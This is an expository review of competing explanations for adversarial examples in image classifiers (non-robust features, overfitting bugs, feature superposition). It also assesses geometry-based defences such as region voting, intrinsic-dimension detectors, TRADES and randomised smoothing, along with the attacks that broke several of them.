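Sometimes the most accurate boundary is a tilted one. Suppose two classes have their centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with standard deviations of 1 horizontally and 0.05 vertically. A classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate is right 84% of the time, and its boundary passes 1 from each centre. The most accurate classifier gives the vertical coordinate 40 times as much weight as the horizontal and is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary passes only 0.12 from each centre. More data would not remove this tilt if the classifier is trained only for accuracy.

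Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that much of the vulnerability of image classifiers is of this kind. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture:

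$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. The vertical coordinate above is non-robust because an attacker who can move each point by 0.12 can reverse the coordinate's average relation to the class.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing only the training pictures. They started with a robust network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they adjusted a second picture, chosen at random, until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to the first, and they gave it the first picture's label. This should leave the robust network's features as the main guide to the label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the usual test set.

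| Training method | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt using an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Rebuilt using a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial | Original | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Robust accuracy at length 0.25 rose from about 4% to 48%, and the second row shows that the rebuilding itself was not the reason. The architecture and ordinary training therefore do not guarantee vulnerability on every dataset. Using this as a defence still requires training a robust network first. The 48% also comes from tests that predate AutoAttack. Ilyas and colleagues tested carefully, with up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and a second attack, but a stronger attack might lower the figure.

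### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In their other experiment, they added a small perturbation, of length at most 0.5, to each training picture to make an ordinary network assign it a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the picture as that class. In one version they chose the class at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". To a person, the second training set looks entirely mislabelled.

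New networks trained on these pictures still learned to classify unaltered test pictures. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, they scored 63.3% after training with random labels and 43.7% after training with shifted labels. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes, they scored 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted version is the better test because a network that relied on what a person can see in its training pictures would call a real frog a horse. The CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted answer only 16.2% of the time. It must have learned "frog" from the perturbations on pictures of dogs, and what it learned must also apply to photographs of frogs. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the effect disappeared. The new network gave the right label 5.8% of the time and the shifted one 65.5%.

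Overfitting alone does not easily explain this result. If the perturbations depended only on accidents of one training run, a second network could not learn anything from them that applied to new pictures.

### Objections and replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. When labels are assigned at random, a picture's original visible content has no relation to its label, so even a slight trace could teach a network something. Goh trained a linear model on ten provably robust features from the random-label data and reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. (He compares this with a total of 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the share is larger than he suggests.) With the shifted labels he got 6.81%, worse than guessing, and he accepted that this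 version probably does depend on non-robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the shifted version partly to deal with this problem.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes an attack whose perturbations contain no useful patterns. The attack searches for a change that fools one network while ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, still give the correct label. It fooled the target network 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples. The new network scored 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned only from the visible content.

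The same replication suggests that the original effect depends on the attack. With ordinary perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, Nakkiran's network gave the true label 23.7% of the time and the shifted label 40.4%. Those perturbations still contained useful patterns, but the network relied more often on visible content.

Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise where the data has no fragile patterns worth learning. The task was to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the data, but after it had been trained to fit 99.9% of its 10,000 training pictures, a change of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test picture. The deep network became vulnerable through overfitting, the mechanism Tanay and Griffin described.

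Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that those that do would remain after the bugs were fixed. That position seems right, and it is more modest than the original paper's title suggests. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

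Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new network might merely be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. They think it copies the old network's features, which would help on new pictures only if they were useful.

### Three features in two dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to the data. A newer explanation is that it comes from how a network stores what it has learned. In this explanation, a feature is a direction in a hidden layer, and the layer represents a picture by adding up the directions of the features present. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so activating one feature partly activates others. Ordinary pictures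 activate few features at once, which keeps interference low, but an attacker can choose combinations of features whose interference adds up.

A small example adapted from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect. A two-dimensional layer has to store evidence for three classes. The direction for "cat" is (1, 0), for "dog" (0, 1) and for "ship" (−0.71, 0.71). The score for each class is the dot product of its direction with the layer's contents.

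A picture with 1 unit of cat evidence, 0.7 of dog and none of ship puts (1, 0.7) in the layer, so cat beats dog by 1 to 0.7. Adding a unit of ship evidence would lower the cat score by 0.71 and raise the dog score by the same amount, although ships have nothing to do with the difference between cats and dogs. The attacker therefore changes all three:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
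| Change, of total length 0.15 | −0.075 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.106 |
| Score after the attack | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

The cat and dog scores are now equal, and any further step in the same direction changes the label to "dog", even though there is still clearly more evidence for a cat. With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, the two scores could be equal only if the evidence for cat and dog were equal. The arrangement of the directions also matters. If the ship direction were (0.71, 0.71), adding ship evidence would raise both scores equally, so this attack would not work.

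### Varying the number of dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on a task of this kind, in which the true class is always the one with the most evidence. The network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_e$ to fill the hidden layer and scores class $k$ with a direction $w_k$. They proved that the most efficient change for replacing label $j$ with label $k$ satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

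The difference $w_k - w_j$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes in the hidden layer, and $W_e^\top$ converts that direction into changes to the input. In the example above, the result is (−1, 1, 1.41), which matches the proportions in the table.

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched the formula closely. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. This agreement is only limited evidence for superposition, because the best attack on any linear network follows the same formula, whether or not its features overlap. Arora and colleagues likewise note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

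The better evidence comes from changing the amount of superposition. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's label also altered the true class. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the networks steadily easier to fool:

| Robust accuracy | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
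|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| With 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Having more classes also gives an attacker more wrong labels to aim for, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while six classes in two dimensions gave 31.0%.

### Tests on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. Attacking these networks also changed the scores of classes that seemed uninvolved. For example, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well when the layer was narrow. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual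 side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. ResNet-50 and another architecture followed the same trend.

This result follows partly from the network's design. With only two hidden dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attack can hardly avoid changing the other classes' scores in a predictable way. A test without a narrow layer is therefore more informative. In that test, stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

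None of this shows that superposition made the transformers vulnerable, and one of the paper's own controls suggests that, at least in the last layer, it did not:

| Dimensions before the output | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Ten dimensions are enough for ten perpendicular class directions, yet the attack still succeeded on most of the pictures the network had classified correctly. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. The figures are at least as strong as evidence against the idea that crowding in the final layer causes vulnerability. Overlaps in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, may still matter.

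### Superposition as a possible primary cause

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether changing superposition affects a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, and whether adversarial training affects superposition. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each one is rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis increased superposition by making the features rarer. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks they compared, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained network as in the ordinary one.

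Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so the first result does not perfectly isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this side effect should have made the networks look more robust. They also found that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition. This fits Stevinson and colleagues' point that the arrangement of features matters.

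In a real network, ResNet18 on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a way to set the level of superposition directly. They compared versions that others had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. The reconstruction was more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Activity that varies in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, however much the features overlap, though Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation. Arora and colleagues say more generally that this measure has untested confounds.

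On this evidence, Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient, not necessary, and the evidence supports this claim much better. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers have no hidden layer in which to store overlapping features, yet small changes to the input still fool them. Superposition could nevertheless be the main cause in deep networks. Testing this would require reducing superposition throughout a real network, keeping the data and accuracy about the same, and measuring robust accuracy again.

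### Why attacks transfer between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because networks trained on similar pictures learn the same fragile patterns. To test this, they trained five architectures on the shifted-label pictures made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of the same design. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they hardly transfer and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true labels.

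Stevinson and colleagues explain the transfer of attacks between networks by how the networks arrange their features. If one network's feature directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between features are the same in both, and so is the best attack. They controlled the arrangement through the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When each class tended to appear together with its neighbours in a fixed circle, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

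The two accounts fit together. In the second experiment, the data made the networks alike, and similar overlaps let an attack on one work on another. Neither account requires every adversarial example to transfer, so Nakkiran's results don't contradict either one.

### One fact at several levels

Most of these explanations can be true of the same network. For example, the pictures could contain a weak pattern that helps to predict the label, the network could store it in a direction that overlaps with others, and the boundary could tilt until a small change to the pattern crosses it. But the explanations conflict in two places.

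One question is whether the tilt improves accuracy on new pictures. Tanay and Griffin expected that it would not in deep networks, but the shifted-label experiment shows that at least some of it does. Nakkiran's black and white pictures show that useless tilt also occurs. These experiments don't measure what proportion of the tilt is useful, so that remains open.

The other disagreement is about where the fragility lies. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a pattern is fragile if a tiny change to the pixels can reverse it, however the network stores it. The results with the rebuilt pictures fit both views, because removing patterns from the data also leaves the network with fewer features to store. The results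 from the transformer with ten dimensions slightly favour Ilyas and colleagues' view, since giving the class directions more room barely helped.

### What each explanation implies for defences

If overfitting is the main problem, cleaner labels and stronger regularisation should improve both robustness and clean accuracy. If fragile patterns are the problem, a defence has to stop the network from using them, either by altering the training pictures or by adversarial training. Clean accuracy should then fall, because the patterns are useful, and training should require more data, because each picture provides less usable information. The leaderboard results are close to this second prediction.

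If superposition is the problem, a defence should give features more dimensions or rearrange the features that interfere. Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off, since superposition lets a network perform like a much larger one. Stevinson and colleagues' results suggest that a defence might not have to remove all superposition. When they kept one class's direction perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. The geometric accounts suggest other defences. The one based on concentration of measure implies reducing errors on noisy pictures, and the one based on perceptual manifolds implies shrinking the set of pictures that a network labels confidently.

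The predictions differ most clearly on regularisation. Tanay and Griffin's linear experiments suggest that penalising large weights moves the boundary away from the data. Stevinson and colleagues warn that the same kind of penalty can squeeze a deep network's features into fewer dimensions and make it more vulnerable. Their weight-decay experiment does not show which prediction is right for deep networks, because they report how well overlaps predicted the side effects of attacks but not how robust accuracy changed.

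## Defences designed from the geometry of the boundary

Several defences are based on specific beliefs about decision regions, so their record is a fairly direct test of whether such knowledge helps. Stronger attacks defeated voting schemes and detectors based on where adversarial examples seemed to lie. Training methods that flatten the boundary or push it away from the data produced real robustness, but usually little or no more than well-tuned adversarial training. Randomised smoothing has a proof of robustness that holds for decision regions of any shape.

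### Voting in a small cube

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) started from the belief that adversarial examples lie just across the boundary and that nearly all the space around them belongs to the correct class. They made adversarial versions of a handwritten 0 that a network labelled 1 to 9, and sampled 10,000 points from a small cube around each. For most versions, the network labelled the majority of these points 0.

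Their defence therefore samples 1,000 points from a cube around the input, runs an ordinary network on each, and returns the most common label. They chose the largest cube that did not reduce accuracy on held-out pictures, which let each pixel value vary by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Three attacks by Carlini and Wagner, which look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, succeeded every time against the undefended CIFAR-10 network but less than 7% of the time against the defended one.

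Other results in the same paper already showed the weakness. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign method fooled the vote on every image when allowed to try all nine wrong labels, with an average change of 0.0079 per pixel, or about two brightness steps. This simple attack tends to overshoot the boundary, while more refined attacks stop as soon as they cross it. Carlini and Wagner's attack also succeeded every time when Cao and Gong configured it to produce high-confidence errors, though this required larger changes.

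*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) describes an attack on this defence that keeps the changes small. The attack looks for a picture that the network misclassifies along with 19 copies shifted in random perpendicular directions. If the network misclassifies all 20, it probably misclassifies most points between them too. The table shows the accuracy of the vote on 100 pictures from each dataset.

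| Pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99% | 93% |
| Smallest change that fools the network | 95% | 71% |
| He and colleagues' attack | 1% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack's changes averaged about 0.25 in straight-line length, compared with 0.18 for the smallest changes. On MNIST, the attack's changes were visible and about twice as large as the smallest changes, but the digits were still easy to read.

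He and colleagues then measured the distance to the boundary in up to 1,000 random directions around each CIFAR-10 image. Around the examples with the smallest changes, the boundary with the correct class was very close in most directions, which explains why voting worked on them. Around their own examples, the boundary was further away. Cao and Gong's belief was therefore true where certain attacks stop, but the wrong class's region extends further and is deep enough to hold most of the cube.

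The boundary around the new examples still differed from that around clean pictures. A classifier trained on the measured distances distinguished the new examples from clean pictures with 90.4% accuracy. He and colleagues did not present this as a finished defence, since a more sophisticated attack might imitate the boundary distances as well.

### Detection by local dimension

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed that the regions around adversarial examples have more dimensions than those around real pictures. They assumed that real pictures lie on a sheet with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel, so it should push a picture off the sheet and into the much larger space around it.

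They estimated the dimension around a picture $x$ from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Like the nearest-neighbour estimate for perceptual manifolds, this estimate is high when the nearest neighbours are all at about the same distance. Four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 give an estimate of 3.5, while four at 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1 give 22.6.

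The detector computes this number in every layer of the network, comparing the input with 100 clean training pictures, and combines the results in a simple classifier. On CIFAR-10, a random adversarial picture from a strong attack had a 98.94% chance of looking more suspicious to the detector than a random clean or noisy one. Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalised a high estimate. It failed on at least 95.7% of pictures in each dataset, even with no limit on the size of its changes.

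An unlimited attack that fails is one of the signs of masking. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the estimate, which depends on which training pictures are nearest. That set changes as the attack alters the picture, so a gradient computed for the current neighbours points in a poor direction. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and looked for changes that made the network confidently wrong. With a per-pixel limit of 0.015, these changes reduced the network's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered pictures as clean, compared with 98% of unmodified ones.

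Ma and colleagues had offered the measure as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence, but it has limits for that purpose too. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found it ineffective on adversarial examples made for a different network, and reported a further limitation when they varied the network's confidence in its errors.

One of Ma and colleagues' results should have raised doubts about the sheet explanation. Random noise also changes every pixel and moves a picture off the sheet, yet noisy pictures had about the same estimates as clean ones. The adversarial pictures stood out only in the last layers of the CIFAR-10 network. More likely, an example just across the boundary has neighbours from two classes in those layers, which raises its estimate. A confidently misclassified picture has neighbours mostly from the wrong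 class, so its estimate looks normal.

### Close to the boundary but resistant to noise

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) is based on a more accurate description of where natural pictures lie. A natural picture is close to the boundary of every other class, but very few directions lead there, so random noise rarely changes its label. Yu and colleagues believed that an attacker would find it hard to make an adversarial picture both close to the other classes and resistant to noise. If the picture is just across the boundary, noise will often change its label back, and pushing it further in to resist noise will move it too far from the other classes.

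Their detector tests both properties. It adds Gaussian noise to a picture and measures how much the network's output changes, then attacks the picture and counts the steps needed to change its label. It rejects any picture that fails either test. The two tests take about five seconds per picture. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and an attack designed to pass both tests, the detector caught at least 49% of adversarial pictures while rejecting 20% of clean ones. An earlier detector caught almost none under the same conditions.

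The defence that used attack steps as a stand-in for distance did much worse in the 2020 audit, where Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Yu and colleagues had warned that CIFAR-10 pictures do not fit their description, because networks trained on them tolerate only about a tenth as much noise as ImageNet networks and the boundary is relatively further away. A failure on CIFAR-10 is therefore weaker evidence against the idea than a failure on ImageNet would be.

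The failure of a similar detector in the same audit shows why the idea itself is doubtful. The detector flagged a picture if noise changed the gaps between the network's class scores too much, and its designers reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the test combines two quantities, the picture's resistance to noise and the network's confidence. Attacks that make the smallest change produce pictures with too little resistance, and projected gradient descent produces pictures that the network classifies with too much confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead took a clean picture of another class and searched for a small change to the attacked picture that would give it the same class scores. The detector caught at most 17% of these pictures. When the search also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

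Yu and colleagues were largely right about natural pictures, but they overestimated how hard it is to make an adversarial picture look the same to the network as a natural one. They saw a conflict between the two tests when they ran their own attack on ImageNet, but in the worst case about half of the attacked pictures passed both. This is an example of what Tramèr and colleagues call a "common misconception", that oddities of examples from standard attacks can reveal all adversarial examples.

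### Fewer occupied regions

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region*, use "decision region" more narrowly, to mean a set of inputs that produce the same pattern of positive and negative values in a network's last hidden layer. They divided the number of regions containing at least one training picture by the number of training pictures. Two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the number of pictures per training step had similar accuracy but ratios of 0.99, meaning almost every training picture was in a different region, and 0.007. The network with the lower ratio withstood attacks better, as it did in most of their other comparisons.

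They then trained networks to pull the activity each picture produces towards the average for the most crowded region of its class. With the VGG-16 network, this gave 61.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 58.2% for adversarial training, and each pass through the data took 13 seconds instead of 81.

These gains are probably not real. The comparison used projected gradient descent with only 20 steps, which left the three undefended networks with between 33% and 40% accuracy. A strong attack with the same limit of 8/255 reduces the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 networks to about zero. Park and colleagues also found that the gradient was exactly zero in some of the failed attacks, as in the one-pixel example of masking. They used AutoAttack to study the trend across networks, but it is also needed for the comparison with adversarial training.

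### Flattening the boundary

The methods that held up better included a geometric quantity in the training objective. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around the training images, and asked whether reducing the curvature directly would have the same benefit.

A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 before the label changes, and its slope in the attack direction is 1. If the loss rises in a straight line, the attacker has to travel a distance of 1. If the slope also increases by 4 per unit of distance, the loss after a distance $r$ has risen by

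$$r + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4r^2,$$

which reaches 1 at $r = 0.5$. The curvature has halved the distance to the boundary.

Their method penalises the difference between the gradient at a training picture and the gradient a short step away:

$$\big\|\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ points in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack and $h$ is the length of the step. It needs only a couple of gradients per picture, while adversarial training runs a full attack. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 41.4% in the original tests and 38.5% under AutoAttack, so most of the gain was real.

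This experiment is better evidence about curvature than comparisons of finished networks, because it changes the curvature deliberately. But it doesn't fully isolate the effect of curvature. The second gradient is taken at a point that a one-step attack would visit, so the network may also learn something about attacked pictures from the penalty.

### Separating two kinds of error

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced a training method called TRADES, based on splitting the error under attack into two parts:

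$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of unmodified pictures that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the boundary for a permitted change to push them across. This split holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its regions.

TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. The first term rewards the correct label on the clean picture. The second penalises any difference between the network's probabilities for the clean picture and for the worst nearby picture that an attack can find. It does not use the correct label, so it pushes the boundary away from the picture without correcting mistakes. The designer weights the second term according to how much clean accuracy they are willing to give up.

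The TRADES network on the leaderboard has the same architecture as the network of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy is about 2 percentage points lower and its boundary error is 11 points lower.

### Giving each picture its own margin

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same limit on the size of the change for every picture. This limit can be too small for a picture far from other classes and too large for one near them. In 2020, Ding and colleagues proposed a method that maximises the margin directly. According to *A Perturbation Resistant Transformation and Classification System for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the method can adjust the limit for each example during training to increase the average margin. For each correctly classified picture, it looks for the shortest change that reaches the boundary and trains the network on the result. Once a picture's margin exceeds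 a chosen maximum, the method stops training the network to increase it.

Yuancheng Xu and colleagues went further in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2023 paper that tracks how each training step moves the boundary. Let $\varphi$ be the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest other score, so that $\varphi = 0$ on the boundary. If a training step raises $\varphi$ by a small amount $\Delta\varphi$ at the boundary point nearest to a picture, the boundary moves away from the picture by about

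$$\frac{\Delta\varphi}{\|\nabla_x \varphi\|}.$$

In the one-pixel example, the score was $10(0.5 - x)$ and the boundary was at 0.5. If a training step adds 0.2 to the score, the formula gives a movement of 0.2/10 = 0.02, which matches the new boundary at 0.52. Multiplying the score by 1,000 leaves it at zero on the boundary, so the formula correctly gives no movement. A training method based on this quantity therefore does not reward that form of masking.

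Xu and colleagues found that a step of adversarial training often moves the boundary away from some pictures but closer to others, including some that were already vulnerable. Their method is designed to move the boundary away from the pictures with the smallest margins first.

### Comparison with adversarial training

The table compares the four methods on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 or 0.031 per pixel. The last column is clean accuracy minus accuracy under AutoAttack.

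| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy first reported | Under AutoAttack | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 46% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| Curvature penalty (2019) | 83.1% | 41% | 38.5% | 44.6% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.9% | 57% | 53.1% | 31.8% |
| Margin maximisation (2020) | 84.4% | 47% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| Boundary dynamics (2023) | 93.7% | 64% | 63.9% | 29.8% |
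| Leader since 2024 | 93.7% | 74% | 73.7% | 20.0% |

None of the four defences failed as badly as the detectors, although AutoAttack lowered the margin-maximising network's accuracy by almost 6 points. That network was much narrower than the one Mądry and colleagues used, so its lower score does not show that the method is worse. The curvature penalty did worse than the plain adversarial training of its time, but needed less computation.

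Much of the advantage of TRADES, which looks like the clearest success in the table, came from people running plain adversarial training for too long. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on test pictures peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls. By stopping at the peak, they reached 53.4% under AutoAttack with plain adversarial training, though their network was wider than the TRADES one.

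TRADES has still been influential. The network that set the 2023 record of 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images used the TRADES loss, so some of the best recipes include the split between natural and boundary error. The boundary-dynamics network also used synthetic images, which probably explains much of its lead over the older methods. Another 2023 network with the same architecture reached 67.3%, with clean accuracy about 1 point lower, but its training data and recipe also differed.

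The leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 models from after 2024, so it can't be used to check newer geometric defences. The history of the detectors is a good reason to discount the figures reported for these defences until someone has attacked them carefully.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label, much as Cao and Gong's defence does. It differs mainly in using Gaussian noise that is much stronger, and in training the network on noisy pictures so that it can still recognise them. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues obtained the first guarantee for such a classifier in 2018, using ideas from differential privacy, a theory about protecting personal data. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the best possible guarantee of this kind.

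Suppose the network labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat", and the noise has standard deviation σ. An attacker shifts the picture by a distance $r$, which shifts the whole cloud of copies by the same amount. The worst case for the defender is that all the copies with other labels lie as far as possible in the direction of the shift, because the shifted cloud then gains as many of them as it can. The boundary in this worst case is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Positions along the shift follow a normal distribution, so a share $1 - p$ of the copies lies beyond the boundary if its distance from the original picture is

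$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

As long as the attacker moves the input by less than $R$, the centre of the cloud stays on the "cat" side, and more than half of the copies are still labelled "cat". Any other arrangement of the errors is better for the defender, so the guarantee holds whatever the region's shape.

With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. If the attacker shifts the picture by 1.0, at least 63% of the copies keep the label. At 1.16, the share could fall to one half and the vote could change.

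Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate how far a picture is from the nearest error. It is only an estimate for the original network, and it was badly wrong for their panda. Smoothing replaces the network with a different classifier, the vote, and the formula guarantees a minimum distance from the picture to the vote's boundary. A thin wedge of the network's errors can come very close to a picture and still contain too few noisy copies to change the vote.

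The formula also helps explain why Cao and Gong's version was so weak. Their CIFAR-10 cube had a standard deviation of only about 0.012 per pixel value. Even if all 1,000 votes agreed, Gaussian noise of that size would certify a radius of only about 0.03. In their experiments, successful changes had an average length of 0.19.

### Certified accuracy and its costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on true robustness, so no future attack can reduce it. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures and 43% of CIFAR-10 pictures. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others raised the ImageNet figure to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification.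 By 2024, another method based on diffusion models had certified over 70% on CIFAR-10. The best network on the leaderboard for the same radius keeps about 85% accuracy under attack, but that figure is an upper bound on its true robustness.

The first drawback is lower clean accuracy, because strong noise hides detail. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1, compared with about 76% for the same network with ordinary training. Better denoising has reduced this loss but not eliminated it.

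The method also requires a lot of computation, because $p$ can't be known exactly and has to be estimated from a sample. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises only to 1.91. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture.

The guarantee also suits straight-line limits much better than per-pixel ones. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 1.74, so certifying all such changes with σ = 0.5 requires at least 99.975% of the copies to agree. For a typical ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, even a limit of 4/255 allows changes of length 6.1, far beyond what current methods can certify for many pictures. Theoretical work from 2020 suggests that choosing a different kind of noise cannot solve this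 problem for large pictures.

### Adversarial training as a counterexample

Adversarial training remains the strongest objection to the claim that better defences require better knowledge of decision regions. It came from robust optimisation, it outperformed every detector discussed here, and simple changes such as early stopping improved it about as much as TRADES did. Even randomised smoothing got its first guarantee from privacy research, and its proof assumes the worst possible region instead of describing the real one.

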